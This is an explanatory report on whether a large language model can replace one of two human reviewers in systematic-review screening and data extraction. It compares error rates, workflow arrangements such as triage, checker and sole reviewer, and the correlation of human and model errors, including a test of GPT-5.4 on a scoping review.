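# Whether AI should replace one of two human reviewers in systematic reviews

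## Why do systematic reviews use two reviewers, and how often do they err?

A systematic review summarizes all the studies on a question, using a method the reviewers fix in advance. The question is usually narrow, such as whether one drug prevents more strokes than another in adults with an irregular heartbeat. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the number of reviews published per year grew from 1,024 in 1991 to 28,959 in 2014.

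Systematic reviews affect most patients through clinical guidelines. A doctor's blood pressure target or a paediatrician's vaccination schedule usually traces back to a team that gathered the relevant studies and worked out what they show together (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*). Drug licensing and insurance coverage also draw on systematic reviews. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, therefore want the review process to be auditable and to hold up if lawyers examine it.

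If the review team misses a study or copies a number wrongly, the error can affect the advice given to many patients. To guard against this, two people usually do the most error-prone steps independently, without seeing each other's work. Whether AI could replace one of them depends on what the second person contributes and how accurate two people are together.

### From search to synthesis

Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes systematic reviews in health and sets standards for conducting them. Its training presentation *Searching for studies* (2022) divides a review into ten steps. The team defines the question, plans the eligibility criteria (the conditions a study must meet to be included) and plans its methods. It then searches databases, applies the criteria to the studies it finds, and collects data from those that qualify. It assesses the risk of bias, meaning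 how far flaws in a study's design or conduct could have distorted its results. Finally, it analyses the results, interprets them and later updates the review. The analysis often includes a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies into a single estimate.

The first of the two steps that matter here is screening, in which reviewers decide which records from the search are eligible. They read titles and abstracts, exclude the plainly irrelevant records, then read the full text of the rest and decide again. Wang and colleagues examined 25 reviews from one American centre whose searches had produced 139,467 records, or about 5,600 per review. Only about one record in twenty remained at the end.

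The other step is data extraction, in which reviewers copy study characteristics and results from each included report into a structured form, such as how many people took part, what dose they received, and how many in each group had a stroke. A trial may report the same outcome at three time points and on two scales, and give a standard error where the meta-analysis needs a standard deviation, so the extractor also has to choose which results to use and convert some of them.

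In dual review, two people do the same step independently and then settle their disagreements, either by discussion or by having a third person decide. Settling the disagreements is called adjudication.

### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 40 are eligible. Ana screens them all, passing 36 of the 40 eligible records and 96 of the 960 ineligible ones. Her sensitivity (often called recall) is the share of eligible studies she finds, which is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Her specificity is the share of ineligible records she rejects, which is 864 out of 960, also 90%. The overall percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide here, because a reviewer who rejected every record would be right 96% of the time but find no eligible studies.

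Suppose Ben screens the same 1,000 records exactly as well as Ana but misses a partly different four eligible studies. If they have only one missed study in common, and a record goes forward when either of them includes it, the pair finds 39 of the 40 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 97.5%. Specificity falls, however, because Ben also lets through 96 ineligible records, and those that Ana had rejected now go forward too, so somebody has to read more full texts of ineligible studies.

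Reviewers accept that drawback because an ineligible record that gets through can still be excluded when someone reads the full text, whereas nobody looks again at an eligible record that both reviewers reject.

The example depends on knowing which 40 records are eligible. In practice, researchers score a reviewer or a tool by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, the set of decisions they take as correct. For screening, this is nearly always the final list of included studies from a review by two or more humans. If those humans all missed an eligible study, it is missing from the reference standard too, and a reviewer or tool that also misses it is not marked wrong.

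### The two-person rule

Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. Its *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires "(at least) two people working independently" to select studies, and requires them to define in advance how they will resolve disagreements. This rule covers the decision to include a study, which reviewers should base on the full text where they can, though people often quote it as if it covered all of screening. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, a second person is "desirable, but not mandatory". Cochrane's list of changes to its handbook, which runs to version 6.5.1 of 2026, shows no revision of this point.

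Other organizations ask for more. *Selection of studies*, part of the manual of JBI, an evidence organization at the University of Adelaide, calls for two or more reviewers at both stages. Standard-setters therefore disagree about whether a second human is compulsory at the stage with by far the most records, which is also the most obvious one to hand to a machine.

Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires two people to extract outcome data independently, because the synthesis and conclusions depend directly on those numbers. The same practice is "highly desirable" for study characteristics, such as the setting or the participants' ages.

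Cochrane recommends using two reviewers to lower the risk of mistakes and to keep one person's biases from shaping the selection. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, draw a similar distinction between random and systematic errors. A random error is a slip, as when a tired reviewer clicks the wrong button or skims past the sentence saying that the trial was randomized. A systematic error comes from applying a criterion wrongly or inconsistently, for instance by reading "adults" as excluding seventeen-year-olds in one record and not in the next. A second reviewer usually catches slips, because two people seldom lose concentration on the same record, but catches a misread criterion only by reading it differently. This is presumably why Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting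 data*, prefer to pair people from different disciplines, such as a methodologist and a topic specialist.

Li and colleagues also point out that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors. Noticing a wrong standard deviation requires checking it against the original report, which hardly anyone does.

### How often screeners miss a study

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues summarize the most direct test of one reviewer against two, a randomized trial from 2020, in *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*. They ran it on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers classify research records. Of 491 volunteers, 280 from 60 countries met the entry conditions. After a training exercise, each received 100 abstracts on either a drug topic (159 people) or a public health topic (121 people) and judged them against written criteria. The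 reference standard for each topic was a published systematic review. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about twelve per abstract, which let the researchers estimate how well a typical single reviewer and a typical pair would do.

Single reviewers missed about 13% of the relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6%; 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, 80.6% to 91.2%). Pairs missed about 3% (sensitivity 97.5%; 95% confidence interval 95.1% to 98.8%). Specificity fell from 79.2% for one reviewer to 68.7% for two, as one would expect when one reviewer's vote is enough for a record to go forward.

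If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would miss a given study 1.8% of the time (13.4% of 13.4%). The trial found 2.5%, but there are too few data to say whether the difference is real. Specificity provides stronger evidence. Independent reviewers would both reject an ineligible record only 63% of the time, compared with 68.7% in the trial. Reviewers seem to be misled by the same abstracts, so a second reviewer tends to add a little less than they would if errors were independent.

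It is debatable how far the 13% applies to professional teams. About three quarters of the participants rated their own screening experience as good or very good, but they were volunteers working on someone else's topic, and each screened only a hundred abstracts. Volunteers on the same platform did about as well in a more recent review, *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (2026). They screened 10,198 records alongside the review team and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 89%. The team attributed the misses to a population that was hard to recognize from abstracts and to a training module with only five practice records.

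Waffenschmidt and colleagues found four evaluations of single screening, covering nine reviewers and 23 screenings. The median reviewer missed 5% of the eligible studies. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience. A separate comparison, *The value of a second reviewer for study selection in systematic reviews* (2019), points to a similar effect, with 4.4% to 5.3% more eligible studies found when a second reviewer took part in a limited form of dual review.

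Individual screenings varied widely around the medians, from no missed studies to 58%. The highest rate came from a reviewer who missed 11 of the 19 eligible studies in one review, and then 19% and 17% in two others. This reviewer had a master's degree in public health and more than two years of screening experience, and had taken part in a trial run on 50 records beforehand. A colleague who screened the same three reviews missed 11%, 6% and none. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that vague review questions were partly responsible, since they leave a lot to interpretation. The colleague missed no studies in the review with the most narrowly defined question.

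Whether a missed study matters depends on what it would have added. In seven of the 23 screenings, researchers had rerun the meta-analyses without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in the three screenings done by the reviewer just described, and barely or not at all in the four done by experienced people. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* notes that a team may also find a missed study later in a reference list or a trial register, or hear of it during the project. Measured miss rates therefore probably overstate what a finished review lacks. However, three of the four evaluations used double screening by humans as their reference standard, so their miss rates exclude any study that both humans overlooked.

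Wang and colleagues report an error rate of 10.76%, which people sometimes compare with the 13% although the two measure different things. They examined 329,332 screening decisions by 85 reviewers and counted a decision on an abstract as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. The error rate by clinical area ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care, but each of those figures is based on only two or three reviews.

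Most of these errors must have been false inclusions. Only about 5.5% of the records were eligible, and at least one reviewer had voted to include each of them, since a record that both rejected would have been dropped. So at most one of the two decisions on each eligible record was a wrong exclusion, and wrong exclusions make up at most about 2.7% of all decisions. In the remaining errors, about 8% of decisions, a reviewer sent an ineligible record on to full text. Often that is what a careful reviewer should do, for example when the abstract leaves out the participants' age. Wang and colleagues concede that uninformative abstracts make some of these errors unavoidable, and that their method cannot detect a study that both reviewers wrongly excluded.

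Their conclusion is that an automated tool with error rates similar to a human's "may be adequate" and could serve as one reviewer in a pair. It is a reasonable inference if the tool's errors are of the same kind as the human's, but a combined error rate cannot show that. A tool that wrongly excluded 5% of all records and wrongly included another 5% would look better than the humans on this measure, and could have lost most of the eligible studies. (One of the study's listed affiliations is Evidence Partners, the company behind the screening software that the reviewers used.)

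### How often extractors get a number wrong

Error rates are higher in data extraction, and the benefit of a second person is harder to see. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimate that around 15% of extracted items contain errors, mostly minor ones such as rounding mistakes. They cite Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, but the results of that paper contain no such overall rate. Mathes and colleagues found six studies, with figures ranging from 8% to 50% because each study counted something different.

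In one study, a statistician checked the data in 34 Cochrane reviews and found errors in 20. About a quarter of the errors were misinterpretations, such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. All the data-handling errors changed a summary result, but according to the researchers none changed a review's conclusions. The reviews had already been published, so the review teams, editors and peer reviewers had all missed the errors.

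A second study examined 27 meta-analyses of standardized mean differences, which express the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that studies using different scales can be combined. The researchers extracted the data for two trials from each meta-analysis again and counted a discrepancy of more than 0.1 as an error. They found an error in at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses. They then fully recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses, and the pooled result was also off by more than 0.1 in seven. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small, so an error of 0.1 is half the size of a small effect.

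A difference between reviewers is not always clearly an error. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013) compared three reviews of hip replacement that had all included the same eight studies. Its researchers treated their own review as correct and counted any difference in the other two as an error. The other reviews chose a different result to extract in 8% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome and the review, and recorded data inaccurately in 8% to 17%. A good part of what such studies count as error is therefore two competent people choosing different numbers from the same article. In this case, the differences had little effect on the pooled results.

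Another study in the same collection had several people extract data from the same trials. Pairs of experienced methodologists got results within 0.1 standard deviations of each other on 61% of trials, and pairs of doctoral students on 46%. For whole meta-analyses, agreement fell to 33% and 27%. In one meta-analysis out of ten, the results differed by at least one standard deviation, which could make a useless treatment look highly effective.

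Experience may have little effect on error rates. When researchers compared extractors with minimal, moderate and substantial experience, all three groups got about a quarter of the items wrong, although the experienced ones tended to be quicker. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol of a later trial, cites an error rate of about 30% for single extraction regardless of experience. However, the trial team's own pilot data had shown more errors among less experienced extractors, and the most errors in numerical results.

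Mathes and colleagues found one direct comparison of extraction methods, based on 30 randomized trials. Two people who extracted data independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person verified. The reported difference of 21.7% is hard to interpret because Mathes and colleagues call it a risk difference in their text and a relative difference in their table notes, and these are separate quantities. Confusing them is a typical extraction error, and the inconsistency appears in a review where one member of the team extracted the data and another verified it. Neither method produced pooled results that differed significantly from the reference standard in any of the six meta-analyses.

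The trial described in the protocol gives a better idea of the size of the benefit. Pairs of extractors worked through 48 studies from four reviews, using three methods in random order. When two people extracted independently and settled their differences, 15% of items were wrong. When one person extracted and the other verified, 16% were wrong. Extraction plus verification had an error rate of 17% when the extractor used software to flag where each item appeared in the article.

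A second screener cuts the misses from about 13% to 3%, while a second independent extractor gains perhaps one percentage point over a second person who only checks the first one's work. The likely explanation is that one vote is enough to keep a study in screening, whereas two extractors have to agree on a single value. If the article is ambiguous, both may pick the wrong value, or they may settle on it after discussion. No one in this trial extracted data unchecked, so we can't tell from it how much a checker adds to a lone extractor.

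### Two humans as the yardstick

Human pairs are therefore an imperfect standard for judging other screening methods. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) compared an AI platform called ISLaR with human reviewers, who disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts. A further researcher decided those cases, and the decisions were then treated as correct. By this standard, the platform made 29 errors in abstract screening, six of them on abstracts the humans had disagreed about. Some of those six may be real errors, but in others the platform may have agreed with the reviewer who was overruled.

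Human mistakes in a reference standard can make a good tool look worse than it is, by counting its correct decisions as errors. They can also make a tool look better than it is if it misses the same studies the humans missed.

The tools now under discussion are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that follow written instructions. For screening, a reviewer gives the model the eligibility criteria and a record's title and abstract, and asks for a decision. The model might answer "exclude" and add a sentence saying that the participants were children. Reviewers can instead ask for a score or allow "unclear" as an answer. Older screening programs had to learn from a batch of human decisions on the same review before they could sort the remaining records, but an LLM can start with the criteria alone. For extraction, the reviewer gives the model the full report and a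 list of items, and the model fills in the form.

An LLM does not get bored after hundreds of abstracts, so it should avoid some of the mistakes that a second human reviewer is there to catch. But it has no more information than a human when an abstract is uninformative, and if it misreads a vague criterion, it may do so on every record, a larger systematic error than most tired reviewers would make.

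Cochrane, JBI and two similar organizations have suggested using AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, which trade some rigour for speed and often have one person screen abstracts alone. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025) cite the 13% figure and write that this use of AI could help reduce the risk. Replacing one of two human reviewers is harder to justify than adding AI to a single reviewer's work, because the pair was missing only about 3% to begin with.

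## Where can AI sit in the workflow, and what does each place do to errors?

A review team can give one reviewer's work to an AI system in at least five ways. The AI can screen records first and pass on only those it accepts (triage). It can judge every record alongside a human without seeing the human's decisions (independent second reviewer), or check decisions a human has already made (checker). It can do a step first and have a human check its output (AI draft with human verification), or do the step with no human judging the same items (sole reviewer). The number of studies the review misses differs greatly among these five roles, even when the model's accuracy is the same.

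We can compare these places in the workflow using a hypothetical review whose search returns 10,000 records, 100 of them eligible. Each human reviewer has a sensitivity of 87% (roughly the single-reviewer figure from the crowd trial that Gartlehner and colleagues summarize) and a specificity of 95%. The AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. At title and abstract screening, a human working alone would miss 13 eligible studies and pass 495 ineligible records, while the AI working alone would miss 5 and pass 990.

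These inputs are illustrative, and real tools vary a good deal. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, on human decisions from one review and then ran it on that review's other 8,277 records. It reached 91% sensitivity and 86% specificity, though the sensitivity figure is rough because there were only 34 eligible records. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* used two of Meta's open models as screening aids. In a test sample, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the eligible records and Llama 4 Scout found 80%.

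Sensitivity also depends partly on the cut-off for including a record. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models rate each record from 0 to 100 and tested cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75. In a review of vitamins for COVID-19, sensitivity was between 87.5% and 93.1% at the two lower cut-offs. At 75 it ranged from 73.6% to 91.7%, and specificity rose above 90% for all three models. Changing the cut-off doesn't always make much difference, however. In a review of antibiotic resistance, Llama 3.1 8B passed nearly every record at all three cut-offs.

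### How to combine two judgments

Under the either-includes rule that Ana and Ben used in the earlier example, the review loses a study only when both reviewers miss it. If reviewers make their errors independently, two humans who each miss 13% of eligible studies would both miss 1.7 of the 100, while a human and an AI that misses 5% would both miss 0.65. The human–AI pair requires more reading, however, because it sends about 1,435 ineligible records on to full text, compared with about 965 for the two humans.

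The opposite rule keeps a record only if both reviewers include it, so either one can lose an eligible study by excluding it. Together, the human and the AI keep 87% of 95%, or about 83 of 100 eligible studies. They lose about 17, more than either would alone, but let through only about 50 ineligible records.

In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) call the two rules "in parallel" and "in series". They tried both on 23 Cochrane reviews with models from 2023 and 2024. In series, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly excluded 99% of all records but kept only 69% of the eligible ones. In parallel, the same two models kept 89% of the eligible records.

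Most pairs of human reviewers adjudicate their disagreements instead. If the adjudicator were always right, the pair would get the advantages of both rules. They would miss only the studies that both reviewers missed and pass only the ineligible records that both passed.

Real adjudicators make mistakes too. In the example, the human and the AI disagree on about 1,400 records, of which about 17 are eligible. An adjudicator who is as accurate as the other humans, and errs independently of them, would wrongly reject about two of the 17, raising the pair's losses from 0.65 to about 2.8 eligible studies. For two humans, losses would rise from 1.7 to about 4.6. Both of the higher figures are probably still too low, because the records people disagree about tend to be the hard ones. Most disputes between a human and an AI are over ineligible records that the AI has included, so the adjudicator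 overrules about eighty inclusions for each eligible study in the pile, and could easily start rejecting records out of habit.

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, propose using human reviewers mainly when models disagree. Humans first screen 10% to 20% of the records to test whether the models are good enough for that review. Three models then judge each record, the team accepts unanimous decisions, and a human decides the rest.

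Across six datasets, the models agreed on about four in five records. In the two new datasets, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet kept 98% and 99% of the eligible records they agreed on. In one of the older datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama agreed on only 61% of the records and still rejected 15% of the eligible ones among them, and no human would have checked those rejections.

### What each arrangement can and cannot catch

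In triage, the AI reads all 10,000 titles and abstracts before any human does. It rejects 8,915 of them, including five eligible studies, and passes on 1,085. Two humans then screen those 1,085 independently and settle their disagreements, making about 2,300 decisions in total. They miss another 1.6 eligible studies, so the review loses about 6.6. The humans can correct any of the AI's false inclusions, but they never see the studies it rejects, so the review would lose five eligible studies even if the humans made no errors.

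Having a single human screen after the AI saves about another thousand decisions but loses far more studies. The human sees only the records the AI keeps, so their losses add up, to about 17 studies in total. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* used a version of this arrangement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first discarded records with clearly unrelated titles, then sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. One human read the abstracts in the top two levels and only the titles in the next two, and two people assessed the full texts. In the team's own validation, each step kept all the eligible records and rejected about 84% of the others. If that held for the whole search, the AI lost no eligible studies, and any losses came from the single human screener.

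Teams can make triage safer by telling the model to pass any doubtful record to the humans, but this quickly reduces the work saved. When Sanghera and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, it found every eligible record but rejected only 42% of the ineligible ones. At that rate, about 5,850 of the 10,000 records in the example would reach the two humans, who would have to make at least 11,700 decisions. The humans would have less work if the AI replaced one of them as second reviewer.

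When the AI is an independent second reviewer, it and one human each judge all 10,000 records. Either can go first, as long as neither decision influences the other. Software then compares the two lists and a person settles the roughly 1,400 disagreements. This takes about 11,400 human decisions, compared with about 21,000 when two humans screen and their disagreements are adjudicated. The AI cannot lose a study by itself, because an eligible record that it rejects and the human includes goes to adjudication. An eligible record is lost without adjudication only if both reject it, which accounts for 0.65 records in the example.

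An AI checker starts after the human has screened all 10,000 records. It goes through the 9,418 that the human rejected and flags about 950 that it would have included, 12 of them eligible. The human looks at each flagged record again, which brings the total to about 11,000 decisions. Because the checker does not review the human's inclusions, this takes about 450 fewer decisions than using the independent second reviewer, but the ineligible records among those inclusions go on to full-text review.

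In theory, a review that uses AI as a checker also loses only 0.65 studies, assuming that the AI doesn't defer to the human's decision and that the human corrects every real mistake on a second look. But people don't always change their decisions when something contradicts them. If the human in the example reversed only half of the 12 wrong exclusions, the review would lose nearly seven studies, more than if the AI had screened alone. Having a different person look at the flags would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

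In the draft arrangement, a human sees each record with the AI's decision on it and makes the final decision. The outcome depends almost entirely on how the human uses the draft. A reviewer who ignores it misses 13 studies, the same as a human working alone, while one who accepts every AI decision misses five. An ideal verifier keeps all the AI's correct inclusions and recovers 87% of the five relevant studies it wrongly rejected, missing 0.65.

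That ideal is hard to reach because a verifier who concentrates on the AI's exclusions has to read 8,915 records to find five mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it even harder.

Drafting is more natural in data extraction, where the AI fills in the form and a human checks each entry against the article. Checking a number, ideally shown next to the sentence it came from, is quicker than finding it. But the human tends to focus on what the AI recorded. If the AI recorded the six-month result and missed the twelve-month one, every entry can be correct and the form still incomplete. The human would notice the omission only by reading the article as an extractor would.

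The AI can also act as an independent second extractor, with a human filling in a separate form. The team settles each difference, so it misses an error only when both wrote the same wrong value. If one copied the standard error and the other misread a decimal point, the mismatch exposes both mistakes.

As sole reviewer, the AI screens all 10,000 records and sends 1,085 forward without a human reading any abstracts. It loses five eligible studies. On these inputs, triage followed by two humans loses more, because the humans screen only the records the AI has kept and can only reject more of them. But they also remove ineligible records, and the AI working alone sends 990 of those forward. If people then assess the full texts, they will remove them. If the AI also does that step, or extracts the data alone, nobody catches either kind of error. A criterion that the model misreads can then distort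 the whole review, with no disagreement between reviewers to reveal the mistake.

The figures below assume independent errors and that people settle all disagreements and flags correctly.

| Arrangement | Eligible studies missed, of 100 | Human decisions on titles and abstracts | Records no human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 1.7 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Human, with AI as independent second reviewer | 0.65 | 11,400 | 0 |
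| Human, with AI as checker | 0.65 | 11,000 | 0 |
| AI draft, human verifies every record | 0.65 to 13 | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI triage, then two humans | 6.6 | 2,300 | 8,915 |
| AI as sole reviewer | 5 | 0 | 10,000 |

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption, since the same abstracts tend to mislead different reviewers. To allow for this, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of eligible studies that each reviewer misses. The chance that both miss a given study is

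p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the share of studies both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent. The second adds the overlap beyond chance, which depends on φ (phi), the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. φ is calculated by scoring each eligible study 1 if a reviewer missed it and 0 if not, then correlating the two reviewers' scores. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of those scores, and it converts the correlation into a share of studies. A φ of 0 means the misses coincide as often as expected by chance, and a φ of 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same studies. A negative φ means each reviewer tends to find what the other misses.

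If reviewers' errors are correlated at φ = 0.3, the two humans in the example miss 5.1 studies, compared with 1.7 if their errors are independent. The human–AI pair misses 2.8 instead of 0.65. The second reviewer still helps, but much less: the human catches 43% of the studies the AI misses, down from 87% with independent errors.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply the same formula to pairs of language models judging whether statements are true. They point out that a pair cannot share more errors than its better member makes. Under the either-includes rule, the human–AI pair therefore loses at most five studies, however much their errors overlap, whereas two humans could in principle lose 13. So accuracy matters a lot in a second reviewer, and one who is very different from the first but careless may be a poor choice.

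Errors overlap most when the same model screens the records twice. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, ran GPT-5.4 on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze, then repeated the run a day later with the same prompt and files. Of 316 eligible records, the first run missed 55 and the second missed 54. Both runs missed the same 40, so the second recovered only 15 of the records the first had missed. If the errors had been independent, the runs would have shared about nine misses. The correlation between their errors (φ) was about 0.68. In the 10,000-record example, pairing the AI with itself at that φ would reduce the number of eligible records lost from 5 to about 3.5, compared with 0.25 if its errors were independent.

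Even that benefit depends on the model's answers varying between runs. The small model used by Yamoah and colleagues made the same decision on each record in all three runs, although they had varied the temperature, a setting that normally makes a model's output more or less random. They also describe always taking the model's most probable answer, which would make the temperature irrelevant. If a model gives the same answer every time, agreement between its runs is no evidence that the decision is right.

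Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often miss the same records. φ, the correlation between two models' misses, can be calculated for screening itself from the results that Sanghera and colleagues report for single models and pairs. Of the 271 eligible records in the 23 reviews, GPT-4o missed 26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 48. They would have had about five misses in common by chance, but they had 17. For the six pairs among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, φ is between 0.30 and 0.41. Pooling the 23 reviews probably contributes to this, because some reviews have vaguer criteria that cause errors in every model, but a record that both models miss is lost whatever the cause.

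Tests on other tasks give similar values. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average φ of 0.39. The pair with the most similar errors, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies. Rewording the prompt barely changed the average, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found averages of 0.46 on a mixture of general tests and 0.38 on a harder test. Errors were slightly more similar between models from the same developer than between models from different developers.

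When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, they found a larger difference, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. This had little practical effect. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another way of reading the verdicts, the order reversed.

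In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Their main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions the rate was 60%, where random choice would give 33%. This measure is more relevant to data extraction than φ, because comparing two extractors' answers won't reveal an error they share. The result suggests that two models filling in the same form would agree on many wrong numbers.

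With three or more reviewers, φ and the error rates are no longer enough to determine how many studies are lost. Chen proves that groups with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often everyone is wrong at once. When 67 models attempted the same 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but it suggests that unanimity rules may fail on a few items however many models a team adds. Triage followed by two humans also involves three reviewers. If φ is 0.3 for each pair among them, the example review loses between 7.2 and 9.4 studies, depending on how many all three would miss.

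Humans' errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. The crowd trial's miss rates for single reviewers and pairs imply a φ of about 0.06, though the confidence interval for pairs is compatible with values from slightly below zero to about 0.27. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the panel of models, and the estimates correspond to a φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli treated the answer most annotators chose as correct, so mistakes made by most annotators were not counted.

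When a model replaces one reviewer, the overlap that matters is between the human's errors and the model's, and there is less evidence on that. Figalová and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Of the 316 eligible records, the review's lead author missed 54 and GPT-5.4 missed 55 in its first run. Both missed nine of the same records, the number expected by chance. A team of four student assistants, who divided the records among themselves, missed 56, including 20 that GPT-5.4 also missed (φ ≈ 0.22). The lead author and the students missed six of the same records, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

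All these values are probably too low. A record could count as eligible only if the lead, the students, GPT-5.4 or another model, Gemini 3, had passed it on for full-text reading, so the calculation leaves out any eligible study that all four missed. The lead also made the final eligibility decisions alone. If the lead misunderstood a criterion in the same way at both stages, the resulting misses would not be counted either.

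Sanghera and colleagues found, as weaker evidence, that models tended to miss more studies in reviews where human screeners also missed more, but differences in the models' sensitivity accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the humans'. Kohli also found that the models' shared errors were mostly not on sentences that human annotators disagreed about. When Kohli shuffled the models' errors among items of similar difficulty for humans, the average correlation between them (φ) fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Models seem to make some mistakes that humans don't, so a human reading the same records has a fair chance of catching them.

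By the formula, if the overlap between two humans' misses has a φ of 0.06, the pair misses about 2.4 studies in the example. A human–AI pair misses fewer if its φ is below about 0.23, which is almost exactly the value for the students and GPT-5.4. The AI's advantage here comes entirely from the assumption that it finds 95% of eligible studies while a human finds 87%. If the AI also found only 87%, the human–AI pair would do as well as two humans only if its φ were no higher than 0.06.

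## Does one human plus AI screen studies as well as two humans?

Tests of human–AI pairs on real records give mixed results. In one comparison, a human paired with a language model found nearly as many eligible studies as two humans. In another, a human–AI pair found less than a quarter as many as two humans did.

### Two humans against a human and GPT-5.4

The most informative comparison comes from the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues, because their humans and models all screened the same 1,131 records. They preregistered the study but added the analysis of pairs later as an exploratory step. The four student assistants practised on 28 records with the lead author before dividing up the full set. GPT-5.4 received the same screening manual as a prompt and screened the records in files of about 100. Humans and models could answer "unclear", which sent a record on to full-text review.

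The lead, the students and GPT-5.4 each missed about 17% of the 316 eligible records when working alone. The table shows the results for pairs, where a record goes forward if either member keeps it.

| Pair | Eligible records missed, of 316 | Records sent to full text, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and students | 6 | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 648 |
| Lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 762 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 648 |
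| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 820 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 548 |

If GPT-5.4 had replaced the students, the review would have missed three more eligible records, a difference that could be due to chance. If it had replaced the lead, the review would have missed 14 more, which is too many to be explained by chance. The lead knew the subject far better than the students, which probably explains part of the gap. The lead also decided alone which full texts were eligible, so any pair that included the lead had an advantage. The lead and Gemini 3.1 Pro together missed no more eligible records than the two humans did, but their choices would have added 115 full texts to check.

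GPT-5.4 never saw the lead's decisions, so we can estimate from the same data how it would have done as a checker. It would have flagged 171 of the records the lead rejected, of which 45 were eligible. The students would have flagged 170, of which 48 were eligible. Few reviews would get such a high yield from either checker, because more than a quarter of the records here were eligible after the lead had removed 4,160 plainly irrelevant ones by title.

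The model was less consistent than its totals suggest. GPT-5.4's runs on 17 and 18 March missed almost the same number of eligible records, but the model changed its decision on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones that only one run kept. A team would therefore have lost partly different studies depending on which day it ran the model. Humans might vary as much, but the lead did not screen everything twice.

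The way the researchers supplied the records seemed to matter more than the day they ran the test. When they gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records in one file, it missed 105 eligible ones, nearly twice as many as with files of 100. Gemini 3 missed 107 with one file and 72 with files of 100. These were single runs, so file size may not fully explain the difference. But a team that copies the model and prompt from a published test could get a much worse second reviewer than the one tested if it supplies the records differently.

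### Other tests on titles and abstracts

Researchers tried to replace one screener with software before LLMs were available. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, had five teams of professional reviewers screen the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression. The reference standard was the 42 trials in a published review. In each team, two people screened 300 abstracts, and the DistillerAI program learned from their decisions. The program then replaced one person for the other 2,172 abstracts, and a second person settled its disagreements with the remaining reviewer.

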